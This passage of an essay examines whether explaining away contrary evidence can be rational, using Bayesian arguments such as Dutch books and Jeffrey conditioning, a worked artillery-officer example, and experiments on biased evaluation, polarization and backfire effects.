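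The objection does succeed against explanations whose assumptions are chosen after the fact. Nobody knows whether, or how strongly, the participants in the death-penalty experiment believed that most experts disagreed with them. Jern and colleagues' model of that experiment shows that the participants could have been rational. To show that they were, someone would have had to ask them about research bias and expert opinion before they read the studies.

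### Conspiracy theories

Believers in a conspiracy theory have many auxiliary assumptions to draw on. They think powerful people secretly arranged an event, and such people could presumably also forge documents and mislead journalists. The philosopher Brian Keeley observed in 1999 that believers can take any potentially falsifying evidence as supporting the theory, or at worst as neutral.

In *Bayesian Belief Protection*, Poth and Dolega (2022) argue that conspiracy theorists can update their beliefs without error. They compare a conspiracy theory to what the philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme, a core of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that scientists can give up without abandoning the core. Under Strevens's formula, one should give up a weakly held auxiliary assumption to keep a strongly held core. Poth and Dolega think the fault appears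 in the long run, when conspiracy theorists fail to settle on a stable set of well-confirmed beliefs.

In these models, people who seem to believe contradictory things can also be rational. Michael Wood and colleagues found that people who suspected a cover-up were more likely to agree both that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces arrived and that he was still alive. Belief in a cover-up can coherently raise the probability of two incompatible stories, for example from 5% to 30% each, but it can't coherently make both more likely than not.

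It is sometimes reasonable to read a denial as a bad sign. Poth and Dolega mention the Nixon administration's first defence in the Watergate scandal, which people were right to suspect. But a denial is evidence of a plot only if innocent officials would have been less likely than guilty ones to respond in that way. Innocent officials might, for example, have answered questions that Nixon's officials avoided.

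A belief protected this way also loses more probability than Poth and Dolega's comparison with science may suggest. Suppose somebody is 90% confident of a plot and, each time a prediction fails, gives up an auxiliary assumption that had seemed 50% probable. By Strevens's formula, each failure halves the odds. After four failures, the probability of a plot is 36%, even though the believer had an explanation every time. Gershman describes how Holocaust deniers must account for the disappearance of six million European Jews, then for immigration records that contradict their account, and then for why anyone would have falsified those records. The whole story is true only if every part is, so if it has five parts that each have a 50% chance, given the ones before, its probability is about 3%.

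A believer can avoid these losses by expecting the failures from the start. If the theory implies that the conspirators will probably hide every trace, finding no trace is hardly evidence against it. But the philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano argues that a theory can be immune to all new evidence only if it is too general to make specific predictions. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not there is a plot can't support the theory either, so someone who protects it this way can no longer count each new cover-up as proof.

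## Whether evidence may be reassessed after it is seen

The Bayesian models of explaining away give each assumption a probability before the evidence is seen. Cohen's officer changes those probabilities afterwards. Conditionalization doesn't allow this change, and under it the officer's probability would stay at 69%. Cohen rejects that rule, so its defenders need an argument, and the best-known one is about betting.

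### Betting against the officer

David Lewis devised the argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts Lewis's proof that, in certain natural situations, an agent who follows any rule other than conditionalization is open to a Dutch book. The bets come at different times, and each looks fair to the agent when the bookmaker offers it. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* (Howson 1993) gives a simplified version that is easy to apply to the artillery.

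Suppose the officer has a settled policy of moving to Cohen's 98.5% if no guns appear, and a bookmaker knows this. The officer will take either side of any bet priced at the officer's probabilities at the time.

1. Before the reconnaissance plane leaves, the officer sells the bookmaker a conditional bet for $69.23. If guns appear, the bet is off and the officer returns the money. If none appear, the officer keeps the money but must pay $100 if an attack follows. The price is fair because the officer currently thinks an attack would be 69.23% probable if no guns appeared.
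2. The officer also pays $7.61 for a ticket that will be worth $29.28 if no guns appear. This is fair too, since the officer gives that outcome a probability of 26%.
3. If the plane finds no guns, the officer becomes 98.5% confident and pays the bookmaker $98.51 for a bet that returns $100 if an attack follows.

The third bet cancels the first, but the officer sold at $69.23 and bought back at $98.51, losing $29.28. The ticket covers that loss exactly, so the officer's net loss is the price of the ticket.

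| | Guns appear | No guns, then an attack | No guns and no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | $0 | −$30.77 | +$69.23 |
| Ticket | −$7.61 | +$21.67 | +$21.67 |
| Bet bought afterwards | none | +$1.49 | −$98.51 |
| Total | −$7.61 | −$7.61 | −$7.61 |

The guaranteed loss per dollar staked is the probability of seeing no guns multiplied by the difference between the planned confidence and the conditional probability:

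$$0.26 \times (0.985 - 0.692) \approx 0.076$$

The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the enemy, but couldn't exploit an officer who planned to conditionalize, because the officer's planned confidence would equal the conditional probability.

A real officer could refuse to bet, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* treats the bets as a way of exposing a tension in the officer's opinions. The officer now thinks $69.23 is a fair price for a bet on an attack if no guns appear, but plans to think $98.51 fair after learning only that none have appeared. According to the entry, this is plausibly a defect in the plan, although it resembles a contradiction less than breaking the laws of probability at a single time does.

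### Plans and changes of mind

The bookmaker has to know the policy in advance. Suppose the officer took the first two bets and then, on seeing no guns, unexpectedly dropped to 40% confidence. The third bet would cost only $40, and the officer would finish $50.90 ahead. A bookmaker who can't tell which way the officer will move doesn't know which side of the bets to take. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that no bookmaker can exploit someone who just adopts new probabilities after seeing the evidence, as long as they are coherent.

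For this reason, *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states the rule as a rule about plans. If people know they will learn exactly one of several things and have a plan for each, each plan should match their present probabilities conditional on that thing.

The officer faces a guaranteed loss even without being certain of following the policy. Suppose the officer thinks there is an even chance of reassessing if no guns appear, and doesn't regard the reassessment as evidence about the enemy. The bookmaker can then make the first two bets depend on both events, and the guaranteed loss halves to $3.81. So Cohen's claim that reassessment carries no risk of a Dutch book is correct only when people hadn't planned the reassessment or assigned it a probability beforehand.

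Howson goes further than Hacking. Following the philosopher David Christensen, he denies that the bets reveal an inconsistency even in a plan. Someone who believes a claim today and rejects it tomorrow has changed their mind without contradicting themselves, and Howson thinks the same is true of someone who accepts different betting odds on different days. He imagines a person who is certain of some fact but fears that a brain lesion will make them doubt it tomorrow. A bookmaker could exploit this forecast, yet the person's present beliefs seem reasonable. Christensen's example is a drug that, an hour after someone takes it, will convince them that they can fly.

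But the people in these examples don't trust the opinions they expect to have. To use the examples as a defence, the officer would have to admit that the reassessment would be a malfunction of the same sort. An officer who does trust the later opinion has no reason to wait for it. Philosophers still disagree about how to separate the two kinds of case. Rachael Briggs proposed a test for ignoring some betting arguments while keeping Lewis's. In *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, Mahtani replies that the test demands too much coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

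Howson still thinks an ideal reasoner would conditionalize on any evidence that wasn't about their own future opinions, because they would have worked out beforehand what each result would mean. Ordinary people discover some consequences of their views only under "the stimulus of fresh information". This defends Cohen's officer better than the lesion does, because an officer who thinks of hidden guns only after none have appeared may be slow but isn't incoherent.

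By 1997 Howson was defending even a planned departure from one's present beliefs as "merely changing my mind". The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo objects in *U-Phil* (2012) that an inductive rule was supposed to show people how to change their minds rationally. Her objection applies to Cohen too, since his officer still needs some reason for choosing 98.5%.

### Evidence that nobody had assessed

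Cohen also argues, citing Shafer and the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, that people often have no earlier likelihoods to stick to. In *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule* (1983), Diaconis and Zabell call this the problem of "unanticipated knowledge". They imagine someone who assigns a probability to each of the eight possible sequences of success and failure in three trials of a new operation. A colleague then mentions that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. The news is relevant, but it isn't an event among the eight sequences, so Bayes' rule can't be applied directly.

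They list several ways to proceed. A person could start again from nothing, or could imagine what they would have thought of the report beforehand and conditionalize on that ("retrospective conditioning"). They could also use a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and judge directly how probable each number of successes now is, without changing the relative probabilities of sequences with the same number of successes. Suppose they originally thought none, one, two or three successes equally probable. After the report they might choose 1%, 9%, 40% and 50%. The report contained nothing about the order of successes, so the three sequences with two successes still share their 40% equally. The probability that the first operation succeeds rises from 50% to about 80%.

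Jeffrey designed his rule for uncertain evidence. If a hazy photograph leaves the officer 60% sure that there are no guns, the rule gives an attack a probability of

$$0.6 \times 0.692 + 0.4 \times 0.973 \approx 0.80$$

The rule therefore relaxes conditionalization in one respect, since it doesn't require anyone to become certain of anything. But it applies only if the evidence leaves the conditional probabilities of 69.2% and 97.3% unchanged, and Cohen's officer revises the first of these.

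Cohen's sources support him when evidence comes as a complete surprise. But Diaconis and Zabell don't suggest that people may discard likelihoods for a result they anticipated, and in Cohen's calculation the officer chose 0.2 and 0.8 before looking. Cohen would do better to appeal to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005), which holds that a change in conditional belief can be basic, meaning that it need not result from conditioning on any fact. On this view, conditioning is a tool in the "art of judgment" and not a valid rule of inference. Jeffrey also left room for such changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves open when people may reasonably assume that their conditional probabilities stay fixed, which is the question the officer needs answered.

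### Explanations that come to mind too late

Sometimes the officer's likelihoods change because the officer has thought of something new. Diaconis and Zabell end with this problem, in which data or reflection forces a person to consider possibilities that were not on the original list. They want to extend the old probabilities while changing them as little as possible, but in 1983 they knew of no general theory for doing so.

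One natural rule is to reduce the probabilities of all the old possibilities by the same proportion and give the difference to the new one. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø later defended a version of this rule under the name *reverse Bayesianism*. If the officer thought one possibility nine times as probable as another, discovering a third is no reason to change that ratio. However, the rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

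Retrospective conditioning can help here. Suppose that after seeing no guns, the officer realizes for the first time that the enemy might attack with bombers instead of artillery. The officer should ask how probable this would have seemed if someone had suggested it before the plane left. If the answer is 10%, the four original possibilities shrink to nine-tenths of their former size. The officer might also realize that the trucks could be a feint to draw troops away from another sector, with no guns and no attack to follow. With 10% for each new idea, the results are:

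| Idea that came too late | Attack, before looking | Attack, after seeing no guns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 69% |
| Bombers | 91% | 78% |
| A feint | 81% | 49% |
| Both | 82% | 60% |

Thinking of the bombers justifiably leaves the officer more confident of an attack than the original calculation allowed. But the missing guns still count against an attack, and the added confidence disappears if the officer also thinks of the feint. So an officer who searches only for ways to save the forecast will reach a distorted answer, even if they assign each discovery a fair probability.

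The possibility of bombers could by itself bring the officer back to 90% only if it had deserved a probability of 35% before anyone looked, and to Cohen's 98.5% only if it had deserved 84%. A competent officer might overlook a possibility that deserved 10%, but would be unlikely to overlook one that deserved 84%. In practice, it is difficult to judge what probability bombers deserved beforehand, because the officer has to do so after seeing no guns, when bombers may have come to seem the obvious explanation.

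The betting argument is weak against someone in this position, because nobody can plan a response to a possibility they have never considered, or quote odds on it. Such a person can still expect surprises in general, and an officer whom this enemy has often surprised should probably have been less than 90% confident from the start.

### How the explanation was found

A person's evidence includes how they learned a fact. Diaconis and Zabell discuss an old puzzle in which two of three prisoners will be executed. Prisoner A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully names B. Prisoner A reasons that either he or C will survive, so his chance of living has risen from one third to one half. But he would have reasoned the same way if the jailer had named C, so he could have reached the same conclusion about his chance without asking.

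His mistake is to conditionalize on "B will be executed" when what he learned is that the jailer *named* B. If the jailer picks a name at random when both B and C are to die, A's chance of survival remains one third. The facts A might have used, that B will die and that C will die, can both be true. Gallow shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that conditionalizing protects people from a sure loss only if the things they might learn exclude one another. When they overlap, a bookmaker may be able to exploit someone who conditionalizes. Gallow suspects that some real evidence overlaps in this way, which would make conditionalization a less general rule than Lewis's betting argument seems to show.

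The officer can make the prisoner's mistake by asking an aide to find something wrong with the sensors. If the aide would return with a complaint whatever state the sensors were in, the officer learns almost nothing about them from the fact that there is one. The officer would learn more if the aide reported a specific and serious fault.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended uneven searches in 2008 for roughly this reason. He thinks beliefs should fit both the evidence a person has and the explanations they have found for it. Suppose the officer checks the plane's camera and finds a cracked lens. The crack is a good reason to distrust the blank photograph, even if the officer would never have checked the camera had the photograph shown guns. But Kelly also thinks that people who know about the tendency to search unevenly should be less confident of the beliefs that have probably benefited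 from it (quoted in Fatollahi 2022, *Conservative Treatment of Evidence*).

How much less confident they are depends on how they treat the evidence they did not examine. Suppose a sound report is right 90% of the time, a flawed report is right half the time, and half of all reports are flawed. An unexamined report is then right 70% of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The officer begins with no opinion and receives one report for an attack and one against, which cancel out. The officer then examines only the report against, with an 80% chance of finding a flaw if there is one.

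If the officer finds a flaw, the contrary report is worthless, and confidence in an attack rises to 70%. If the officer finds none, the contrary report is more trustworthy than before. Its ratio goes from 3/7 to 1/5, and confidence falls to 32%. The officer should expect to find a flaw 48% of the time, so the average of the two results is still 50%. A one-sided search is therefore harmless if the officer draws the right conclusion from each outcome. Two common mistakes make it harmful:

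| How the officer treats the reports | If there is a visible flaw | If the search fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 70% | 32% | 50% |
| Ignores a failed search | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Assumes the favourable report is sound | 90% | 64% | 77% |

So a person who knows that they searched unevenly for flaws can still take into account a flaw they found. But they have to remember that nobody checked the favourable report, and give more weight to a contrary report that survived checking. If they can't remember which reports they examined, they have good reason to follow Kelly's advice and lower their confidence.

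### When uneven scrutiny is worthwhile

Fatollahi defends the uneven search itself on practical grounds. Nobody has time to check everything, so it makes sense to concentrate on the evidence that would change a person's beliefs most if it were genuine. Fatollahi calls the size of this change the evidence's *consequentiality*. For an officer who is 90% confident of an attack, a contrary report with a ratio of 1/4 is more consequential than an equally strong favourable one, just as missing guns would change the officer's confidence more than visible ones.

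This argument favours checking surprising evidence, which isn't always unwelcome. For an officer who is only 10% confident of an attack, a report in favour of one would matter more than a report against, so by Fatollahi's reasoning the officer should check it more closely, even if he badly wanted to be proved right about an attack. How likely the evidence is to be genuine also matters. A stranger's absurd theory of the universe would change a great deal if it were true, but people can reasonably ignore it because it almost certainly isn't.

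Fatollahi also defends *closing inquiry*, which means setting evidence aside with little or no scrutiny when a belief is already very probable. The amount by which an observation E should change confidence in H is

$$\left|P(H \mid E) - P(H)\right|$$

A contrary report with a ratio of 1/4 would lower confidence most, by 33 points, for a person who starts at 67%. It would lower confidence by only 3 points from 99%, and by about 0.3 from 99.9%. An officer who is already that confident and has other work to do might reasonably not investigate the report.

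The danger is that small changes add up. Five independent reports of this strength would reduce 99.9% confidence to 49%, although the first would barely have moved it. The officer can set each one aside only if all five stay on file. Fatollahi's definition of discounting evidence allows for this, since it doesn't require forgetting the evidence. Fatollahi accepts that either practice may have worse effects in people who do forget, but otherwise thinks the long-run dangers are small and that extra scrutiny of contrary evidence may even work against a person's beliefs. The two reports suggest one way this could happen, since a contrary report that has survived examination is stronger evidence than a favourable one that nobody has examined.

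None of this allows the officer to treat a contrary report as confirming. Fatollahi is concerned with purported evidence that a person isn't yet ready to accept. Once they accept it as genuine, Fatollahi considers it irrational not to adjust their beliefs to it. Even a completely successful search for flaws only raises a contrary report's likelihood ratio to 1, which makes the report neutral.

### Ambiguous evidence and predictable drift

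Dorst's defence of predictable polarization is more radical, because on his view a rational person can know in advance which way their opinion will probably move. Most people know, for example, that an hour spent looking up an odd symptom online will leave them more worried.

Dorst argues that the standard Bayesian models, which forbid such predictable changes, leave out *ambiguous* evidence, which can leave a rational person unsure how to respond. In his example, people see a string with missing letters and judge whether any word fits it. Someone who finds a word can be certain that there is one, but someone who finds none may wonder whether they have missed something obvious, and Dorst thinks they should stay close to their original 50% confidence that a word fits.

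Suppose that when there is a word, the person finds it half the time. They will then find one in a quarter of all puzzles. If they stay at 45% in the rest, their average confidence will be

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 \approx 0.59$$

They first thought that half the puzzles had solutions, and could foresee that their estimate would rise. Dorst proves that each step like this can be expected to make a person more accurate, and that no bookmaker can exploit it. But a long series of such steps can lead the person to an opinion they would originally have thought wrong.

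An obvious objection is that someone who knows they miss half the words should fall to 33% when they find none, which keeps their average confidence at 50%. Staying at 45% is more accurate than not searching, but less accurate than falling to 33%. The average squared difference between confidence and the truth is 0.25 before the search, 0.177 for the person who stays at 45%, and 0.167 for the person who falls to 33%.

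Dorst can answer that evidence is ambiguous precisely when people don't know how to make this correction. That is plausible for someone's first puzzle but less so for their hundredth, because by then they could have checked their answers and learned how often they miss a word. People seldom get to check their answers in politics, so the defence may work better there. Even so, knowing which way one's beliefs tend to drift already seems to be a reason to correct them somewhat.

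In an essay for Phenomenal World, Dorst applies the same idea to contrary studies. Someone who believes that cutting corporate taxes doesn't help the economy reads one study of five countries that supports this and another that contradicts it. They have time to examine only one. If they find a flaw, such as a global boom during the years of the contrary study, they know what to make of the study, but if they find none, they can't tell whether it is sound or they have missed the flaw. Dorst concludes that they should examine the contrary study, because they think it is more likely to be misleading and so are more likely to find a flaw there.

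The advice about where to look is reasonable and close to Fatollahi's, but it doesn't imply that a failed search should count for nothing. With the officer's two reports, a failed search lowered confidence from 50% to 32%, and a person who found the result ambiguous should still lower theirs somewhat. Dorst acknowledges that he can't show that people's actual habits are rational, only that they could be.

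The missing guns resemble the missing word in Dorst's puzzle, because guns in plain view are clear evidence, while an empty gun line may mean only that the officer has overlooked something. An officer who couldn't tell how good the sensors were might therefore stay close to 90% after a failed search, but Dorst's reasoning gives the officer no reason to go above that figure.

### Two questions to ask about a revision

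Someone who has just explained away a contrary result should first ask whether they could have foreseen doing so. If the officer knew that the sensors had been poor all week, the officer should have lowered the estimate of their reliability before the plane left, which would also have made any sighting of guns weaker evidence. If the officer knew only that they usually find some excuse, they should have allowed for that habit in the original forecast. The betting argument does not apply to a revision that the officer could not have foreseen, but the revision still needs a reason that would have been a good one beforehand.

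The second question is whether the people reassessing the evidence would have made the same effort after a favourable result. An officer who had seen guns would probably not have gone back to the radar to check whether the trucks were civilian. If the officer goes back only when the guns are missing, and stops as soon as the trucks look military, the search will tend to produce the answer the officer wanted.

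Answering "no" to the second question doesn't always discredit the reassessment. The physicists who found the fault in the neutrino detectors would hardly have checked them as carefully if the neutrinos had arrived on time, but they were right to check. However, someone who checks unfavourable results more carefully isn't justified in treating the favourable ones as if they had passed the same examination. If the officer rejects a blank photograph because of a cracked lens, every earlier photograph from that camera is suspect too, including those that seemed to show preparations for an attack.

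## What people do with contrary evidence

Psychologists' experiments mostly measure how people rate contrary evidence and how their opinions then change. These measurements are enough to distinguish people who give the evidence less weight from people who treat it as support for their view. Psychologists have rarely asked people whether they could have foreseen that they would explain away a result.

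### The death-penalty experiment

The best-known evidence comes from a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies the experimenters had invented, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One method compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, while the other compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted it. The experimenters swapped which method supported which conclusion for half of the students, so that a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results.

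The students first saw only a study's result and reported how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about its methods, some criticisms and the researchers' replies, rated the study, and reported the change in their views again. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the averages. Positive numbers mean a move towards capital punishment:

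| What the students had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the study that found deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result of the study that found none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details of the study that found deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details of the study that found none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When the students knew only the results, both supporters and opponents of capital punishment moved in the direction of each result. After reading the details, each group reported moving further towards its original view, whichever study it had read. The last two rows add up to a shift of 1.5 points towards capital punishment among supporters and 1.7 points away from it among opponents. Supporters who had read a whole study against deterrence said they now favoured the death penalty more, which is reversal if we take their reports at face value.

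The reversal may have been smaller than that. Students asked the same question twice may take the second to be about the whole study or only about the details. If they took it to be only about the details, their two answers have to be added together. Supporters then moved down 0.7 points on learning the contrary result and back up 0.7 after reading the details, so they ended where they had started. Opponents moved up 0.4 and then down 0.9, a net reversal of half a point.

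The evidence that people discount contrary studies is clearer. On the same scale, supporters rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, giving the favourable one an average of 1.5 and the contrary one −1.6. Opponents gave −2.1 to the study that found deterrence and −0.3 to the one that found none. MacCoun quotes one supporter who praised the "carefully selected group of states" when the comparison of neighbouring states favoured deterrence, and another who found "too many flaws" in the selection when the same method gave the opposite result.

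Experiments suggest that people scrutinise evidence more closely when it contradicts their beliefs. MacCoun describes one by Michael Mahoney in which experts in behaviour modification reviewed versions of a manuscript with identical methods but different results. Reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with their views. Those who received unwelcome results were also more likely to notice a typing error that Mahoney had left in by accident. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, likewise found that people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker as a result. This extra scrutiny can uncover real flaws, as it did with the typing error.

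### How to measure a change of mind

Lord and colleagues asked the students how their attitudes had changed, which people may not know, instead of comparing their attitudes before and after the experiment. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found polarization on capital punishment in self-reported changes. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found the two sides moving apart on average. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao report that some people shifted from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, an effect they call real but infrequent. They distinguish it from a shift from neutral to moderate, which may only mean that someone has formed an opinion.

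Measuring attitudes twice has its own drawback, because people's second answers can drift toward the middle of the scale, which could hide a small amount of polarization. Bardolph and Coulson (2018), in *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*, gave 141 students three arguments on each side of one issue, either the death penalty or animal testing, and nothing to read on the other. On the issue they had read nothing about, the students' second answers were still about a sixth closer to the middle of the scale than their first. For example, one supporter of animal testing went from 3.59 to 2.97 on a scale from −5 to 5.

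After correcting for the drift, Bardolph and Coulson found that two things predicted how a student's attitude changed: which side's arguments were stronger, according to students in earlier studies, and which side's arguments the student had overrated. Good arguments still changed the students' attitudes, even though the students were biased in judging them.

A control group deals with both problems. In their main experiment on capital punishment, Guess and Coppock used the 1979 materials with new dates but assigned people at random to six different pairs of reports. A report could find deterrence, find the opposite or be inconclusive. The experiment had 686 participants, by the corrected count in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, the average effects of one report were:

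| | A report that found deterrence | A report that found the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | +0.12 | −0.36 |
| Opponents | +0.31 | −0.20 |

Every effect was in the direction of the evidence, and the contrary reports had larger effects. This doesn't prove that people gave contrary evidence extra weight, because supporters started near the top of the scale and had little room to go higher, and a confident person who follows Bayes' rule will also move further on contrary evidence. But there was no reversal and no obvious discounting of contrary evidence. Opinions on the death penalty itself moved less. One contrary report lowered supporters' approval by 0.33 points, while a report that found deterrence had an effect on opponents too small to distinguish from zero.

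One of the six groups, with 118 people, received one report on each side, as in 1979. Guess and Coppock also asked them the original questions about how their views had changed, and the answers followed the original pattern. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards capital punishment and opponents 3.1 points away from it. People therefore reported polarization even though the experiment's random comparison found none. Perhaps people partly restate their views when asked how those views have changed. In any case, the most famous evidence of reversal depends on a question that seems to make reversal appear.

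Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can't rule out a minority whose beliefs move against the evidence. If one person in ten moved away from a report's conclusion and the other nine moved towards it, the average would probably still move towards it.

### The backfire effect

Political scientists use the words "backfire" and "backlash" when a correction or an argument strengthens the belief it disputes. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some people became more convinced of a false claim, such as one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, after reading a news article that corrected it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran 36 versions of the experiment on different issues and found a backfire in only one. For a later book, they tested more than fifty corrections and found no backfires.

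Guess and Coppock found no backfire in two other experiments. One presented invented research on gun control to 2,122 Americans within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, and hardly changed anyone's mind. The other showed 1,169 people videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher minimum who saw two videos against it proposed a minimum wage $1.70 lower, on average, than supporters who saw one video on each side. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, and the other was close to zero.

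Alexander Coppock reviews this research in *Persuasion in Polarized America*, the first chapter of his book. The book argues that opposed groups usually change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. The typical effect is about five percentage points, and half to two-thirds of it is gone after ten days. Coppock thinks backlash has probably occurred somewhere but is "definitely not the norm".

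Two kinds of exception should be considered separately. In two studies, Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who already disliked vaccines less willing to get vaccinated. But they were measuring intention, and a person could accept the correction and still be put off by being reminded of the subject. The other exception is what Coppock calls a *group cue*. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Democrats like it less. This reversal is real and often sensible, since an opponent's support is some evidence that the bill does things they would dislike.

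People also sometimes draw opposite lessons from the same event. MacCoun describes research by Scott Plous on a breakdown at a nuclear facility that caused no catastrophe. After reading about it, supporters of nuclear technology felt safer and opponents felt less safe. Supporters took the breakdown as evidence that the safeguards work, while opponents took it as evidence that they are needed. Either reaction could be sound, depending on how many breakdowns a person had expected and how much they had trusted the safeguards.

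### Intelligence analysts

Most of these participants were students or members of the public with opinions about politics. Two experiments come much closer to the situation of Cohen's officer, a professional who has to make a forecast.

In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989), Army intelligence analysts worked in pairs on a realistic battlefield scenario. They chose which of three routes the enemy was most likely to attack along and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports each. In each round, three reports supported one of the two leading routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. The analysts stated their confidence again after each round. At the end, they rated all 45 reports from −2 to +2 for how far each contradicted or supported the route they thought most likely.

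The evidence was balanced, but the analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognized contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They also often rated contrary reports as neutral and sometimes took them for enemy deception.

Discounting alone can produce this result. Suppose two analysts are 60% confident of one route over another, and each report doubles the odds of the route it supports. After nine reports on each side, they should still be 60% confident. If they discount contrary reports so that it takes two to cancel one supporting report, they end at 97%. An observer who saw only their confidence would think they had counted some contrary reports as support, when they had only discounted them.

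Citing a 1987 report on this research, Cohen writes of a tendency to rate items as favouring the initial hypothesis, which sounds like reversal, but the 1989 paper mostly describes discounting and neutrality. Of the responses in that paper, only suspicion of deception could justify a true reversal, because an enemy who plants signs of an attack in the north is probably planning to attack somewhere else. But the enemy could equally have planted the reports that agreed with the analysts' forecast.

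### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tried to repeat this result and to separate how much weight people give to evidence from whether they read it as for or against a hypothesis. Their 24 participants worked for a research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. The participants had to explain a 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. The Navy had considered three causes. The crew might have rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device to kill himself and others.

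Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15. After each round they divided 100 points among the three causes. They also rated each item from −2 to +2 for each cause, and Cheikes and colleagues compared these ratings with their own. The early items favoured ramming and sabotage, but much of the later evidence counted against them. By the experimenters' ratings, friction had the best support in the end, yet participants still gave ramming the most points on average. This is only weak evidence that they clung to their first impressions, because their ratings of the items didn't always match the experimenters'.

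The more confident participants were of a cause after one round, the more favourably they tended to rate the next round's evidence on it, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation was 0.39 for the items that the experimenters thought relevant to a cause, excluding the few that participants had read in the opposite direction. For example, a person who favoured sabotage might rate an item that supported it +2 where someone else rated it +1.

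People read evidence in the opposite direction in only 14 of 984 ratings. In 11 of those 14, they took a contrary item as support, which is about 4% of the 264 ratings of contrary items. Cheikes and colleagues conclude that current beliefs affected how much weight people gave to evidence but not whether they saw it as confirming or disconfirming.

The second half of that conclusion is a little too strong. Nine of the eleven reversals concerned the cause that the participant favoured at the time, although fewer than half of the contrary items can have concerned a favoured cause. Nine cases are too few to prove much, as Cheikes and colleagues recognize, and some may have been honest disagreements with the experimenters. The items that the experimenters considered neutral provide a larger sample. When participants treated one of these as evidence for or against a cause, they took it as support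 in 69% of cases for the favoured cause and 61% for the others. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. So participants did sometimes reverse contrary evidence, perhaps more often for favoured hypotheses, but they discounted it far more often.

Half of the participants used a method called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer and others recommended to intelligence agencies. The analyst draws up a table with a row for each item of evidence and a column for each hypothesis, and fills in how well they fit. The aim is to make analysts consider every hypothesis each time and pay particular attention to evidence against them. Cheikes and colleagues tested it by comparing the correlations between earlier confidence and later ratings:

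| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| No experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

The method greatly reduced the correlation for beginners but made no significant difference for experienced analysts, the people it was designed for. However, the groups were tiny, and they also followed different rating procedures. People who used the method rated each item as they read it, while the others read all 60 before rating any. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign that this affected the experienced analysts' ratings, but they couldn't rule out an effect on the beginners' ratings, so it might explain the beginners' result.

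A correlation between confidence and later ratings also needn't mean that one caused the other, since background knowledge could explain both. A participant who knew something about explosives might have doubted from the start that friction could set off the powder, and given little weight to later evidence for friction for the same reason.

### Invented explanations

Ratings measure how much weight people give to evidence but not what they say to themselves about it. In *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024) asked people to explain conflicting evidence in their own words. In their first experiment, 119 people read a description of a student called Tom W., which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had written decades earlier. The description was said to be based on psychological tests "of uncertain validity"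 and made him sound orderly, mechanical and uninterested in other people. Participants guessed what he went on to study. They then learned that he was training to teach disabled children, and had to explain how this fit with the description.

Only 8% doubted the description, though the experimenters had practically invited them to. Another 75% added an auxiliary assumption, for example that Tom had a hard time growing up and wanted to help other children. Such assumptions were less common in a story about a social situation, where 47% added one and 42% doubted the original report, and in a story about the physical world, where the figures were 35% and 60%.

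A second experiment gave 29 people pairs of conflicting reports from named sources, some plainly more credible than others. People could simply have believed the more credible source, but in 27% of cases they invented an auxiliary assumption. They did this most often (38% of cases) when a strong source contradicted an earlier weak one, even though changing one's mind should have been easiest then. With so few people, the differences between conditions could have been due to chance.

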